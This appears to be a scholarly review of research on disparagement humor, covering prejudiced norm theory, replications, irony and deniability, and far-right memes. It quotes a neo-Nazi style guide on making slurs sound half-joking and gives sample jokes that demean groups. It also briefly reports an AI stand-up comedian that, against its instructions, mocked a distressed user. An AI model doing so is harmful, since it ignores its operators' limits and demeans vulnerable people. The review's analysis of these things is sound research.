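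Researchers could keep a post the same and change only its surroundings. Schmid suggests that people who visit a meme board expect entertainment, which puts them in a humor mindset where they take hostile content less seriously. In *The Thin Line between Harmful and Benign*, Schmid and Greipl (2025) studied humorous and non-humorous hate speech in humorous and neutral social media contexts. According to a summary by Schmid and colleagues, participants found the humorous hate speech less hostile and more socially acceptable. The summary does not report whether the context affected their judgments.

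If people judged the same hateful post more mildly in a humorous context, its content could not explain the difference. They might instead judge it more harshly because it stands out among harmless jokes.

The samples limit how far these findings apply. In the 2026 experiment, 86% of participants were students, and many came from a seminar on the broader topic, so they may have been unusually alert to hostility. All participants in Schmid's two earlier studies were White. The researcher, a young woman, was also present while students judged sexist memes, which may have made some of them readier to condemn the memes. This probably raised the ratings for jokes and plain posts alike, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

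Neither experiment measured whether participants thought a post was morally wrong, and their ratings of hostility don't show this. The term "socially acceptable" is ambiguous, since some participants may have reported what they accept themselves and others what they expect society to accept.

### People who think jokes are just jokes

People differ in how seriously they think anyone should take a joke. The psychologist Gordon Hodson and colleagues introduced the idea of cavalier humor beliefs in 2010, along with a six-item scale to measure them. People who score high on the scale agree that jokes are just fun and that finding other people's differences funny does no harm.

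In Schmid's experiment, students with stronger cavalier humor beliefs were more lenient about hostility, whether or not it came with a joke. They classified fewer of the humorous memes as hostile (a correlation of −0.56), and also fewer of the memes that contained no joke (−0.55).

Schmid and colleagues found much the same. For each additional point on the five-point scale of cavalier humor beliefs, participants rated the posts 0.33 points less hostile and 0.40 points more socially acceptable on average. These beliefs had no detectably larger effect on how hostile or acceptable people found the joke than on how they rated the explicit insult, though they did make the joke seem funnier. But the experiment was too small to detect any but fairly large differences between the joke and the insult, so it may have missed a special leniency toward jokes.

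Hodson and colleagues regard cavalier humor beliefs as a legitimizing myth, a respectable-sounding idea that people use to justify the dominance of some groups over others. On this view, someone who says that jokes are just jokes may be expressing an attitude toward the targets as well as toward humor, which would explain why these beliefs predict leniency toward plain insults. In Schmid's experiment, students with stronger cavalier humor beliefs also had more sexist attitudes, though the correlation was moderate (0.35). Alternatively, some people may be slow to take offense at anything, which would make them lenient toward both jokes and insults without any wish for dominance.

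Cavalier humor beliefs may help explain differences between groups. Men in Schmid's experiment scored 4.71 out of 7 for these beliefs and women scored 3.39. Once Schmid accounted for these beliefs and sexist attitudes, men and women did not differ in how many memes they called hostile.

Buie, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Where's your sense of humor?*, report a similar pattern for politics in two experiments with 449 people. Liberals were more offended than conservatives by memes that violated norms about care and fairness, while conservatives were more offended by memes that violated norms about loyalty, authority and purity. Conservatives were more favorable toward the memes overall, which Buie and colleagues attribute to conservatives' stronger cavalier humor beliefs.

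There is some evidence that humor makes hostile content more acceptable especially to people who already sympathize with its message. In the *When Memes Are Mean* experiment, White participants saw a meme that derogated Asians, presented as either humorous or serious. Those who were more supportive of stereotyping found the meme more acceptable than other participants did, especially when it was humorous. This differs from the Munich results, where the people who were lenient about jokes were about equally lenient about plain hostility. The meme result fits prejudiced norm theory, which holds that disparagement humor signals to prejudiced people that discrimination is tolerated.

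### The target and the teller

The target of a joke made a large difference in Schmid's interviews. People generally found memes about people of color and refugees the most hateful. They judged memes more mildly when they had mixed feelings about the target, as some did about gay men. Both men and women accepted a meme that stereotyped women, and only a minority thought it went too far. One woman said that sexist jokes amused her because "we're socialized in a sexist way". A 23-year-old man thought a meme about blind people could be quite funny but that jokes about Hitler and Jews crossed the line.

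Earlier experiments that Schmid reviews had similar results. People find disparaging jokes more offensive when the jokes target low-status groups, and when they themselves belong to the target group and have met similar hostility before. When a joke targets an individual, people's reactions also depend on whether they like that person. In *Why disparagement humor is funny*, Rice (2025) showed participants disparaging memes, some about Joe Biden, then US president. People who disliked Biden were more amused by the memes about him, and people who liked him were more offended.

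These findings show that people judge jokes about some targets more mildly than jokes about others, but not that joking excuses more hostility toward some targets. The same people might also judge a plain insult to a blind person more mildly than one to a Jewish person. To test whether joking excuses more for some targets, researchers would need to use a joke and a plain version for each target and compare how much more mildly people judge the joke. Schmid's experiment on memes had both versions but only one target, women.

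Who tells a joke can matter as much as what it says. A French woman told Schmid that a meme about terrorists in France would be worse coming from a German neighbor than from her French cousin. Because the cousin belongs to the group the joke is about, the woman would not feel that an outsider was lecturing her. Robertson (2025), in *Jesting boundaries*, a master's thesis on support for "cancelling" comedians, argues that people object less to the joke than to what they think it reveals about the comedian's mind. If so, words that seem harmless from someone they trust could seem hateful when they suspect the speaker means them.

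Anonymous posts are a problem in these experiments because people who would normally consider whether the joker meant it have little to go on except the joke. Schmid's participants did not know who had made or shared the memes, and in the later experiment the posts came from invented strangers.

Other people's reactions also influence judgment. In the experiment with memes about Asians, participants objected more often after seeing an objection from a commenter whose race wasn't stated. An objection from an Asian commenter did not have this effect. Participants may have thought the Asian commenter was defending a personal interest, though the result alone can't establish that.

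### When the comedian is an AI

If people judge a joke by what it reveals about the teller's mind, they might judge an AI system's joke differently, since many people doubt that AI has a mind. Most research on AI comedians has examined only whether they are funny.

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *A funny companion*, told some participants that their jokes came from an AI companion and others that they came from a person. Everyone read the same Chinese puns from a computer program. The two groups (57 participants in the final sample) rated the puns about equally funny, but recordings of their brain activity differed. In the AI group, the jokes produced a weaker response of a kind that researchers associate with words that don't fit their context, and a stronger late response that they associate with emotion and evaluation. Rao and colleagues think participants had expected little of the AI companion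 and were revising their opinion of it.

Rao and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Bower and Steyvers, in which people who had to guess where a joke came from tended to attribute the poor ones to AI. When the researchers labeled the jokes, people found the same joke about equally funny whichever label it had, so an AI label does not seem to stop people from being amused. But Rao and colleagues deliberately left aggressive and dark humor out of their own experiment, so it does not show whether people excuse a cruel joke.

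*Not Human, Funnier* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. The researchers interviewed five people with experience of comedy. One had stopped making jokes about people with poor English because he had come to see such jokes as bullying. Comedians call mocking people with less power than oneself "punching down". The researchers then built an AI stand-up comedian on an OpenAI model and instructed it to joke about being a machine, make fun of powerful institutions and avoid vulnerable groups.

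Each of 32 participants watched this comedian and a simpler version told only to host a comedy show. They rated the machine-themed comedian funnier, at an average of 4.89 compared with 3.72. The theme may not be the only reason, because this comedian also had instructions about comic technique and paused after its punch lines, while participants complained that the simpler version left them no time to react.

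In group discussions afterward, participants liked the AI comedian's jokes about its own limitations, such as the claim that its dream is a "404 not found" error. One participant would accept some offensive material from it, such as taunts about AI taking people's jobs. But participants reacted badly when it made fun of people in distress. Despite its instructions, it had joked about a user crying over a boyfriend who wouldn't text back, and suggested rebooting him. They also objected to jokes about whole social groups, and one worried that the system would reproduce prejudices from its training data.

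These comments suggest that people do not excuse everything an AI comedian says. They don't show whether people forgive an AI comedian more or less readily than a human one, because Huang and colleagues compared two AI comedians and did not ask for moral ratings. No experiment seems to have measured how morally wrong people think a harmful joke is when an AI system tells it.

The nearest result is from Tay and colleagues, who found that people expressed less disgust at disparaging jokes when robots performed them than when human actors did. But disgust is not the same as moral judgment, and people may react differently to a robot's body than to text from a chat model.

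A better experiment would present the same hostile content $c$ as a joke and as a plain statement, and attribute each version to either a person or an AI system. For each teller $t$, the reduction in severity due to joking would be

$$\Delta_t = s(c, \text{plain}, t) - s(c, \text{comic}, t)$$

Comparing $\Delta_{\text{AI}}$ with $\Delta_{\text{human}}$ would help explain why people are lenient about jokes. If they are lenient because they assume that a person who jokes doesn't mean it, those who think an AI system never means anything should judge its jokes almost as harshly as its plain insults, so $\Delta_{\text{AI}}$ would be small. If they are lenient because they are amused, the two reductions should be similar, since people seem to find the same joke about equally funny whether it comes from a person or an AI system.

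Participants would also have to say whom they blame. Someone who thinks an AI system can't mean what it says may judge its joke mildly but still hold the company that built it, or the user who asked for the joke, fully responsible.

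## Whether jokes change what people tolerate afterwards

Prejudiced norm theory predicts that after hearing a sexist joke, prejudiced people will be less likely to object to sexist behavior, such as a manager patronizing a new employee an hour later. This is separate from whether they forgive the joke itself. Psychologists have tested this prediction by giving people jokes and then asking them about something else, such as a sexist incident or a budget.

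### Prejudiced norm theory

Ford wrote in The Conversation that prejudiced people mostly conceal what they believe because they fear criticism, and that they need some signal that it is safe to express it. Ford and Ferguson (2004), in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, proposed that disparagement humor can be that signal. Their argument has four premises:

1. A joke invites people into an uncritical humor mindset, so a joke that belittles a group implies that people here can take discrimination against it lightly.
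2. This becomes a shared norm only among listeners who accept the invitation.
3. The more prejudiced people are against the group, the more likely they are to accept it.
4. Prejudiced people are therefore more likely to perceive a norm of tolerance around them, and they use it to decide how to act.

The prediction can be written as an equation. Let $P$ be a person's prejudice against a group, and let $J$ be 1 if the person has just heard a joke that belittles the group and 0 otherwise. The person's tolerance of discrimination is

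$$Y = a + bP + cJ + kPJ$$

The joke changes tolerance by $c + kP$, where $P$ is a person's level of prejudice. The theory predicts that $k$ is positive, so the effect grows with prejudice. People with little prejudice may not be affected at all, so an experimenter who looked only at the average could miss the effect.

The joke should also leave $P$ itself unchanged. *Disparagement humor and prejudice* (Ford, Richardson and Petit, 2015) reviewed the research and concluded that disparagement humor releases prejudice people already have and does not seem to make them dislike the targeted group more. Telling such jokes may affect people differently from hearing them. *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of health cartoons, cites earlier findings that telling disparaging jokes can strengthen the teller's negative stereotypes of a group, but not their negative attitudes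 toward it.

The evidence for the four premises is uneven. On the humor mindset, *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism* (Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1992 study by Bill and Naus, in which men considered incidents of sex discrimination harmless and acceptable when they saw them as funny. But men who already thought the incidents were harmless may have found it easier to laugh at them.

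Ford's 2000 experiment is more informative because he tried to change directly how people interpreted the humor. People tolerated a sexist event more after sexist humor, but the effect was weaker when he had told them to interpret the humor as they would a serious message. This suggests that a joke's effect depends on how people take it as well as on its content. The instruction may also have hinted that the experimenter disapproved of sexism, which would itself signal a norm against it.

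Ford and colleagues cite several studies which found that sexist people are more likely to take sexist jokes uncritically. Evidence for the last premise, which is more ambitious, comes from a 2001 study by Ford, Wentzel and Lorion. They asked people to imagine being managers who had made sexist remarks to a new female employee. Men high in hostile sexism (antagonism toward women) expected to feel less bad about the remarks if they had first read sexist jokes than if they had read nonsexist jokes or serious sexist statements. They also thought that the people around them would tolerate the remarks, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference in how bad they expected to feel.

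### Budget cuts and beliefs about fairness

In 2008, Ford, Boxer, Armstrong and Edel used a task closer to real discrimination than reacting to an imaginary remark. Students recommended how to divide funding cuts among campus organizations. After sexist humor, men higher in hostile sexism recommended larger cuts to a women's organization. Triplett (2011), in a thesis that Ford supervised, writes that the humor replaced the situation's nonsexist norms with a norm of tolerance.

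In a 2013 experiment, Ford and colleagues tested whether jokes also affect what people say about society. They had 80 American men fill in a questionnaire on hostile sexism and then imagine listening to the staff of a local newspaper. One group read sexist jokes that the staff told each other, another read neutral jokes, and a third read serious statements with the same message as the sexist jokes. The men then said how much they agreed with certain claims, for example, that relations between men and women are generally fair.

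Among men who had read the sexist jokes, those higher in hostile sexism were much more accepting of current gender relations (a standardized slope of 0.66). The relationship was almost absent after the serious statements (−0.01) or the neutral jokes (0.08).

This design comes closer than Schmid's experiments to comparing a joke with the same content stated plainly. In earlier research, people had rated the statements just as sexist as the jokes but less funny. If the sexist content alone had encouraged the men to speak freely, the statements should have done so too. But participants also read a note saying that the statements reflected what the speakers really believed. The speakers therefore differed in sincerity as well as humor, and an openly sexist colleague may make even a sexist man more cautious.

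The sample was small, with about 27 men per group. Hostile sexism also happened to vary more among the men who read sexist jokes (a standard deviation of 0.99) than among those who read neutral jokes (0.55), which makes a relationship easier to find in the joke group. Ford and colleagues did not measure what norms the men perceived, so this experiment does not test the norm explanation.

The theory also implies that jokes matter more when they target groups toward which public attitudes are mixed or changing. If nearly everyone already thinks it is fine to despise terrorists, people have no suppressed prejudice for a joke about terrorists to release. *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* (Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford, 2019) found that people in Santiago, Chile, saw public attitudes toward gay men as mixed or changing but considered prejudice against politicians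 completely acceptable. Disparaging jokes made prejudice against gay men seem more acceptable. Other experiments found effects for jokes about Muslims but not for jokes about terrorists.

In one of the experiments with jokes about Muslims, 101 non-Muslim Americans imagined refusing to let a Muslim employee serve customers in a burqa. The more prejudiced participants expected to feel less bad about this after reading anti-Muslim jokes than after reading serious anti-Muslim statements or neutral jokes. The corresponding differences in how they thought others present would react were not statistically significant ($p = 0.19$ and $p = 0.15$). A supplementary analysis within the joke group linked prejudice, perceived norms and guilt, but participants had reported on norms and guilt at about the same time, so people who felt little guilt may have assumed that others would not mind either. The evidence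 that jokes work by changing perceived norms is therefore weaker than the evidence that they change what prejudiced people say.

### A replication that failed

In a study of 107 men, Thomae and Viki (2013) reported that sexist jokes made those high in hostile sexism more willing to commit rape. Thomae later repeated the experiment twice with McLatchie, using larger samples, in *Sexist jokes don’t appear to increase rape proclivity among men high in hostile sexism* (McLatchie and Thomae, 2023). They preregistered both attempts, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and they knew of no earlier preregistered replication of the effect.

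The men first answered questions about sexism and then read five jokes. In one group four of the jokes were sexist, and in the other only one was. Both groups then read descriptions of date rape and said whether they would have behaved as the man did.

The analysis used the same kind of equation as above, except that $J$ was 1 for the mostly sexist set and −1 for the other. Switching to the mostly sexist set therefore changes the predicted answer by $2(c + kP)$, where $P$ is how far a man is above the average in hostile sexism. The last column of the table gives this change for a man one point above the average.

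| Study | Men | $c$ | $k$ | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomae and Viki | 107 | 0.14 | 0.09 | +0.46 |
| First replication | 268 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Second replication | 262 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

In both replications, $k$ was negative, the opposite of what the theory predicts. McLatchie and Thomae then combined all three studies and calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.04, so the results were about 25 times more probable if hostile sexism made no difference to the effect of the jokes than if it made the kind of difference they had expected.

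The original study's two key p-values were 0.03 and 0.05, and McLatchie and Thomae calculate that its evidence for the effect in hostile sexists was inconclusive even at the time. Small studies that happen to find a large effect are easier to publish than ones that find nothing, so published studies can make an effect look bigger than it is.

The replications have weaknesses too. McLatchie and Thomae recruited the men online and did not check whether they were paying attention. Some pasted in irrelevant text when invited to write a joke, though excluding them hardly changed the results. The men also rated the control jokes as moderately sexist, which the original participants had not. The control group read one sexist joke, so the experiment compared heavy exposure to sexist jokes with light exposure. If a single joke is enough to suggest that sexism is acceptable, this comparison would understate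 the effect.

McLatchie and Thomae do not conclude that prejudiced norm theory is false. A joke might make a snide remark seem tolerable without making rape seem tolerable, because almost everyone condemns rape. But like the experiment that failed, several of the experiments on milder outcomes had small samples, looked for an effect that depended on prejudice, and used imagined situations. Many came from Ford and his collaborators. Preregistered replications of the experiments on tolerance and funding would be more informative than further variations on them. It is plausible but not established that disparaging jokes briefly make some prejudiced people more tolerant of discrimination.

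### Whether amusement is enough

Ford and his colleagues' results may have a simpler explanation. If amused people are more lenient about everything, jokes could increase tolerance without changing anyone's idea of the norms.

Moral dilemmas provide some support for this. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large stranger into its path. Most people say pushing him would be wrong, perhaps because the thought of it is so unpleasant. Amusement might counteract that feeling.

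Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) found that people were more willing to approve of pushing the stranger after they had seen something funny. Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer (2011) found that mirth made people more permissive in such dilemmas, whereas elevation, the uplifting feeling of watching someone do good, made them less permissive, so good moods in general can't explain the result. Both studies used inoffensive comedy, so people were not picking up from the jokes the idea that killing was acceptable. Approving of the push is not clearly a moral failing, since the push kills one person to save five, so these results do not show that amused people would tolerate ordinary cruelty.

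In the experiment on gender relations, neutral jokes did not have the same effect as sexist ones, even though people in a pilot study had found them about as funny. This suggests that amusement alone does not make people more tolerant of sexism. But the pilot study measured only average funniness. Men who are hostile toward women probably enjoy sexist jokes more than other men do, so they may have been unusually amused as well as unusually ready to perceive a norm. Telling people to read jokes as serious messages could likewise have reduced both their amusement and their sense that sexism was acceptable.

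Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing sexist jokes with nonsexist ones that hostile men enjoy just as much. If amusement matters, both kinds should increase the men's tolerance of a sexist event equally, but if the norm matters, only the sexist jokes should increase it.

In *When Dark Humor and Moral Judgment Meet in Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Brigaud and Blanc (2021) gave 136 female students in France either six dark jokes or six harmless ones that were about equally funny. In one of the dark jokes, a lawyer asks a coroner why he certified a man's death without checking for a pulse, and the coroner replies, "Did you find his head?" The students then decided in four dilemmas whether it was appropriate to kill one person to save several others. In two of the dilemmas, the killing would also save the person who did it.

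Students who had read dark jokes approved of killing more often than students who had read harmless ones, but only in dilemmas where the killing would save themselves as well as other people. On average, students approved of killing in 55% of these dilemmas and in 19% of those where it would save only other people. The two groups were in similarly good moods after the jokes, at 5.97 and 6.13 on a nine-point scale, so mood is unlikely to explain why the first group approved more often.

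Brigaud and Blanc suggest that dark jokes make the killing seem more benign, especially when people also have a selfish reason to accept it. But every student read jokes, so the experiment can't show whether the dark jokes made students more willing to approve of killing or the harmless jokes made them less willing. No group read about death without humor, and thinking about corpses might by itself make people more concerned with saving their own lives. With only two dilemmas of each kind, the result may also depend on the details of those stories.

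### Jokes against prejudice

A joke might also suggest that prejudice is unacceptable. Saucier, Strain and colleagues (2018) tested this in *What do you call a Black guy who flies a plane?* The usual answer to the riddle in the title is "A pilot, you racist," which makes the target of the joke a listener who expected an insult. In three studies, they compared confrontational riddles like this one with riddles that disparaged Black people and with neutral riddles.

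The disparaging riddles could make people less inhibited about expressing prejudice, which gives prejudiced norm theory some support from outside Ford's group. But people often took the confrontational riddles to be disparaging too, and those riddles could then have the same effect. A joke that leads the listener to expect a racist punch line works only if the listener notices that it never comes. Saucier and colleagues think confrontational jokes might still strengthen norms against prejudice, but their evidence is weak.

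Open ridicule of bigots is harder to misunderstand. *Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention That Reduces Dehumanization* (Gallardo, Moore-Berg and Hameiri, 2023) tested a three-minute video in which young Muslims read out and laugh at hateful comments about a fire at a Muslim preschool in Florida. The researchers compared this video and nine other materials with no intervention in a sample of 2,349 people. Only the video reduced both support for anti-Muslim policies and dehumanization of Muslims, the tendency to see them as less than fully human. The effects were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

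A month later, Gallardo and colleagues again questioned 313 people from the video and no-intervention groups. The effect on policy support had disappeared. The remaining difference in dehumanization was 0.10 standard deviations and not statistically significant, though the follow-up was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

A preregistered second study tested whether the humor had caused the earlier result. Some of the 677 participants watched a shortened version of the video, others a version with the laughter and funny reactions edited out, and a third group a video about a national park.

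| Measure | Funny version | Serious version | National park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanization (lower is better) | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Readiness to dismiss the message as a joke (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.40 |
| How seriously Muslims take hate speech (0 to 100) | 70.9 | 76.4 | 71.9 |

The serious version reduced dehumanization as much as the funny one, so the humor was apparently unnecessary. Gallardo and colleagues think viewers may have responded to seeing Muslims they could relate to. Neither version directly reduced support for anti-Muslim policies in this study.

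However, compared with people who saw the serious version, those who saw the funny one were more willing to dismiss its message and thought that Muslims took hate speech less seriously. This resembles the humor mindset, although here the targets of the abuse were the ones making light of it. A joke against prejudice may therefore encourage viewers to take prejudice less seriously, even if it also makes them think better of the people who suffer from it.

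Jazaieri (2025) found, however, that satire damaged its target's reputation more than direct criticism did. This is compatible with the results on dismissing a message, because people may ignore the argument in a satirical sketch and still think less of the person it ridicules. It suggests that humor can change opinions of an individual, even if disparaging jokes mostly leave attitudes toward groups unchanged.

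### How other people react

If jokes influence behavior through norms, the reactions of other listeners should matter. Gutiérrez, Carretero-Dios and colleagues (2018), in *It's funny if the group says so*, gave 195 people either neutral jokes or jokes that disparaged their own group, and told them whether the group favored or rejected such humor. People found the jokes funnier when they thought their group favored such humor.

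Norms may also affect whether people excuse cruelty. Psychologists call the ways people set aside their own moral standards, so they can do harm without feeling guilty, "moral disengagement". Calling an attack a joke is one of these ways. Zhu, Ou and Zhu (2022), in *Aggressive humor style and cyberbullying perpetration*, asked 305 Chinese students to imagine telling a friend about trouble in a relationship. The friend responded with sarcastic put-downs in one version and gentle humor in the other.

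Students who read about the put-downs scored higher on moral disengagement, which predicted higher cyberbullying scores. This indirect effect was stronger among those who thought other people would tolerate such humor (1.02) than among those who thought others would not (0.61). Zhu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that tolerant norms help people with an aggressive sense of humor justify bullying.

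The measurements do not support such a strong conclusion. A sample question about cyberbullying asked how often the main character in the story would say nasty things online, so students may have been predicting that character's behavior rather than reporting their own intentions. An item on the moral disengagement scale described aggressive jokes online as just a way of joking, which is close to the cavalier humor beliefs that Schmid measured. The students also knew from the start that the study was about aggressive humor and cyberbullying, so they could easily have guessed what answers the researchers expected.

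Thomas, McGarty and colleagues, in *‘That’s Not Funny!’ Standing Up Against Disparaging Humor*, came closer to observing behavior by building a fake video-sharing site and asking people to rate and comment on its clips, one of which made fun of gay people. Some participants saw angry comments from earlier users, some saw amused comments, and some saw none. Angry comments made participants more likely to challenge the joke as prejudiced, but amused comments did not have a corresponding effect.

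A single objection might therefore weaken the impression that everyone present accepts a joke. But in another experiment, Thomas and colleagues found that confrontation met with more resistance when the disparaging remark was humorous. Jokes may therefore protect a norm of tolerance partly by making that norm harder to challenge.

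## How to tell satire and irony from sincere hostility

People have to decide whether a joke is hostile before they can object to its hostility. They often can't tell from the wording, because irony depends on whose opinion the speaker is expressing.

### Echo and pretense

Suppose Diana recommends a restaurant to Nausicaa and Richard. The main course is bad, and Nausicaa tells Richard, "The food is really succulent!" She thinks the food is bad, but telling Richard so can't be her main aim, since he already knows. *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023) uses this example to compare two accounts of what she is doing.

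On Sperber and Wilson's echoic account, Nausicaa is repeating a thought that she attributes to someone else, here Diana, and showing that she finds it ridiculous. On Clark and Gerrig's pretense account, she is playing a person who would say such a thing sincerely, and she expects Richard to see through the act. She is then mocking the remark, the person she is playing, and anyone who would believe that person. Wilson (2006) notes in *The pragmatics of verbal irony* that some scholars think the two accounts can't be told apart and others have combined them.

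On either account, an ironic speaker need not mean the opposite of what she says. After the same lunch, Nausicaa could ask Richard whether he remembered to get the restaurant's business card. A question has no opposite, but hers is still ironic because she is mocking her earlier hope that the place would be worth a second visit.

Both accounts explain how a satirist can use bigoted words against bigotry, by echoing a bigot or playing one. But bigots can be ironic too. On Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site, someone replied to a topic about Syrians "invading" a beach by calling them "our brothers" and asking whether people tired from war shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) classifies this as hateful sarcasm. The writer is apparently echoing people who welcome refugees, to mock that welcome. The makers of *All in the Family* did the same with Archie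 Bunker's lines, except that they were imitating a bigot. A reader who recognizes irony therefore still has to work out whose view the speaker is rejecting.

### What a reader without context can miss

Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review experiments on how people recognize irony. In a 1984 experiment, a character who had found her way said "We are definitely lost!" Participants were more likely to think she was being ironic if someone had said earlier in the story that they were getting lost, which gave her a remark to echo. In a 1997 experiment, participants found the same statements more sarcastic when they came from people in jobs associated with irony, such as comedians. A later experiment found that the speaker's job mattered more when the situation didn't favor either reading.

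A screenshot of a post may leave out who wrote it and what came before it. A reader may then take irony literally, or excuse a sincere insult because it looks like irony.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $\pi$ be the share of people in some online forum who sincerely hold a hateful view, and suppose everyone else there is a satirist. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the words $w$ are sincere is

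$$P(\text{sincere} \mid w) = \frac{\pi\, P(w \mid \text{sincere})}{\pi\, P(w \mid \text{sincere}) + (1-\pi)\, P(w \mid \text{satirist})}$$

If satirists imitate the bigots perfectly, both groups are equally likely to write $w$, and the expression reduces to $\pi$. The words then provide no evidence about sincerity. The same sentence would be 5% likely to be sincere in a forum where 5% of the members are bigots and 90% likely in one where 90% are. Real satirists usually exaggerate or leave other clues, but these help only readers who notice them.

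Software that reads only the text has the same problem. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting misinformation, notes that satire resembles misinformation in its emotional language, villains and unfalsifiable claims. The tool can mark ironic texts as uncertain, but it cannot determine which of them are satire.

### Deniability

Some speakers want it to be unclear whether they are joking. The ambiguity gives them deniability, because they can gain from the hostile reading of a remark and say they were joking if anyone challenges them.

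The clearest evidence that people deliberately disguise hostility as joking is a style guide for writers at the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website. According to HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook*, the guide's stated goal was to spread nationalism and antisemitism to a mass audience. The Forward's *Leaked Playbook Shows How The Daily Stormer Makes Anti-Semitism Cool* quotes the guide's advice that racial slurs should sound "half-joking" and that outsiders "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not". The guide's author then admits that this is a ploy and that he really wants to murder Jews.

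*Only Playing* (NGuessan, 2024) describes a woman who had chanted "Foreigners out, Germany for Germans". After social media users identified her, she said she had "merely participated in a meme." Some of the people NGuessan met while researching far-right memes and trolling similarly said they were only playing at fascism, or that they chose racist positions because these caused the most outrage. Others said that fun and memes helped to spread far-right narratives but that their own reasons were serious. The excuse of only joking can therefore be true of one person and false of another who posts the same meme.

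*Memes, humor, and the far right's strategic mainstreaming* (Schmid, Schulze and Drexel, 2024) analyzed 1,200 memes from German-language far-right Telegram channels. VOX-Pol's summary of the study, *Unmasking the Dark Side of Humour*, compares such memes to a Trojan horse because humor makes extreme views seem more acceptable and lets the sender disown them. Content analysis can show what the memes contain, but not why people shared them or whether they persuaded anyone.

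Deniability may also help the audience. Schmid and colleagues note that "just a joke" can be a socially acceptable excuse for a prejudice that people would otherwise hide. Someone who would be ashamed to share an open insult can share a meme instead and use the same excuse as its creator.

How people respond when others take their joke as sincere may be better evidence of their intentions than the excuse they give. A satirist who imitates bigots has failed if bigots take the imitation as support, and so has a reason to correct them. Someone who benefits from the hostile reading has no reason to correct admirers, and may disown that reading only when critics object. But silence alone is weak evidence of hostility, since many people never learn how strangers have understood their posts.

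### Three tests

Intentions are often hard to establish, so it helps to examine the joke and its effects as well. A reader can ask what remains if the joke is paraphrased plainly, whom it attacks, and whether it would do the same damage if nobody laughed.

Metin and Keküllüoğlu's annotators applied the paraphrase test by reconstructing what the writer of a sarcastic post meant before deciding whether the post was hateful. The beach comment might become "Refugees who go to the beach don't deserve our sympathy", which is clearly hostile. Under a topic asking whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, another user wrote that minibus and taxi drivers do. A plain version would be that the question is silly, and the annotators labeled the post sarcastic but not hateful.

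*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) provides harder examples. In an Arabic joke, a clever Sa'idi (a person from Upper Egypt) is like Superman because both are fictional. The paraphrase "No Sa'idi is clever" keeps the whole insult. In an English joke, a man compares his wife to treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The paraphrase, that he killed and buried her, is violent but makes no claim about wives or women in general, so anyone who objects that the joke makes light of domestic violence has to argue from its likely effects.

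A more detailed paraphrase may help with far-right memes. Postigo-Fuentes (2026) proposes looking for a group identity, a thesis and a solution. For example, a meme might set "us" against "them", claim that "they" are dangerous and imply that someone should expel them. A meme is more extreme when it divides the groups more rigidly and its solution is more drastic, even if the picture is silly.

People don't always agree on the paraphrase. Metin and Keküllüoğlu measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.755 for hate speech and 0.659 for sarcasm when three annotators worked separately, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After discussion, the annotators disagreed about only five posts. Morreall objects that jokes about stereotypes don't assert them. If he is right, turning the Superman joke into "No Sa'idi is clever" adds an assertion that the joker never made.

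Satirists and bigots can quote each other, but asking whom the joke attacks tells them apart. The target of the joke about taxi drivers is presumably people who believe in conspiracies, although the joke names only the drivers. However, the audience may perceive a different target from the one intended, as with the riddle about the Black pilot.

A joke can also have more than one target. Suppose a cartoon mocks a minister for welcoming migrants and draws the migrants as rats. The drawing demeans the migrants, even though its creator could truthfully say that the target is the minister. The test therefore has to cover everyone the joke degrades, including people in the background.

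Working instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous in a comic song as in a manual. Asking whom the song attacks would miss the danger, because it need not attack anyone. Similarly, if a roast reveals a private person's home address, the joke doesn't reduce the risk that someone will go there.

The harm of demeaning content depends much more on how it is read and who hears it than the harm of dangerous instructions does. The Superman joke could be affectionate teasing between two friends from Upper Egypt and humiliating when an employer tells it to a Sa'idi job applicant. Silence from listeners could reduce the damage by showing that nobody approves, or increase it if the target hears only an insult. So it makes sense to consider tone and audience when judging a demeaning joke, but not when judging whether instructions are dangerous. AI developers' written rules on humor make a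 similar distinction.

False information is harder to judge because the harm depends on whether readers believe it. People who believe a satirical article that gives the wrong date for an election may miss the vote, even if others find it funny. A clear sign that the article is satire would reduce this harm, but the same sign on weapon instructions would not make them less dangerous.

### The "two buttons" meme

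In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating character can't choose between two buttons. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

One moderator thought the meme violated Facebook's rule on hate speech, and another thought it violated a rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it, and the user appealed. The Oversight Board is an independent body that can overrule Facebook on individual posts, and its *“Two buttons” meme* decision required the company to restore the meme.

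Facebook objected to the second button because it called a whole people criminals. The company accepted that users may repeat hateful statements to condemn them, but argued that the sweating character could be condemning or embracing these statements. Most of the Board's members considered the two buttons together. Someone who says both that a genocide never happened and that its victims deserved it is contradicting themselves, and people commonly use this cartoon to expose contradictions. The majority concluded that the user was attributing both statements to the Turkish government to criticize it, which is close to the echoic account of irony.

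A minority thought the user might be endorsing the statements. The surrounding discussion did little to clarify this, because the comment was a reply to a picture of a person in a niqab (a face veil) on a page about religion. The minority accepted that satire involves ambiguity but thought it should be clear whether the satire attacks the Turkish government or the Armenian people.

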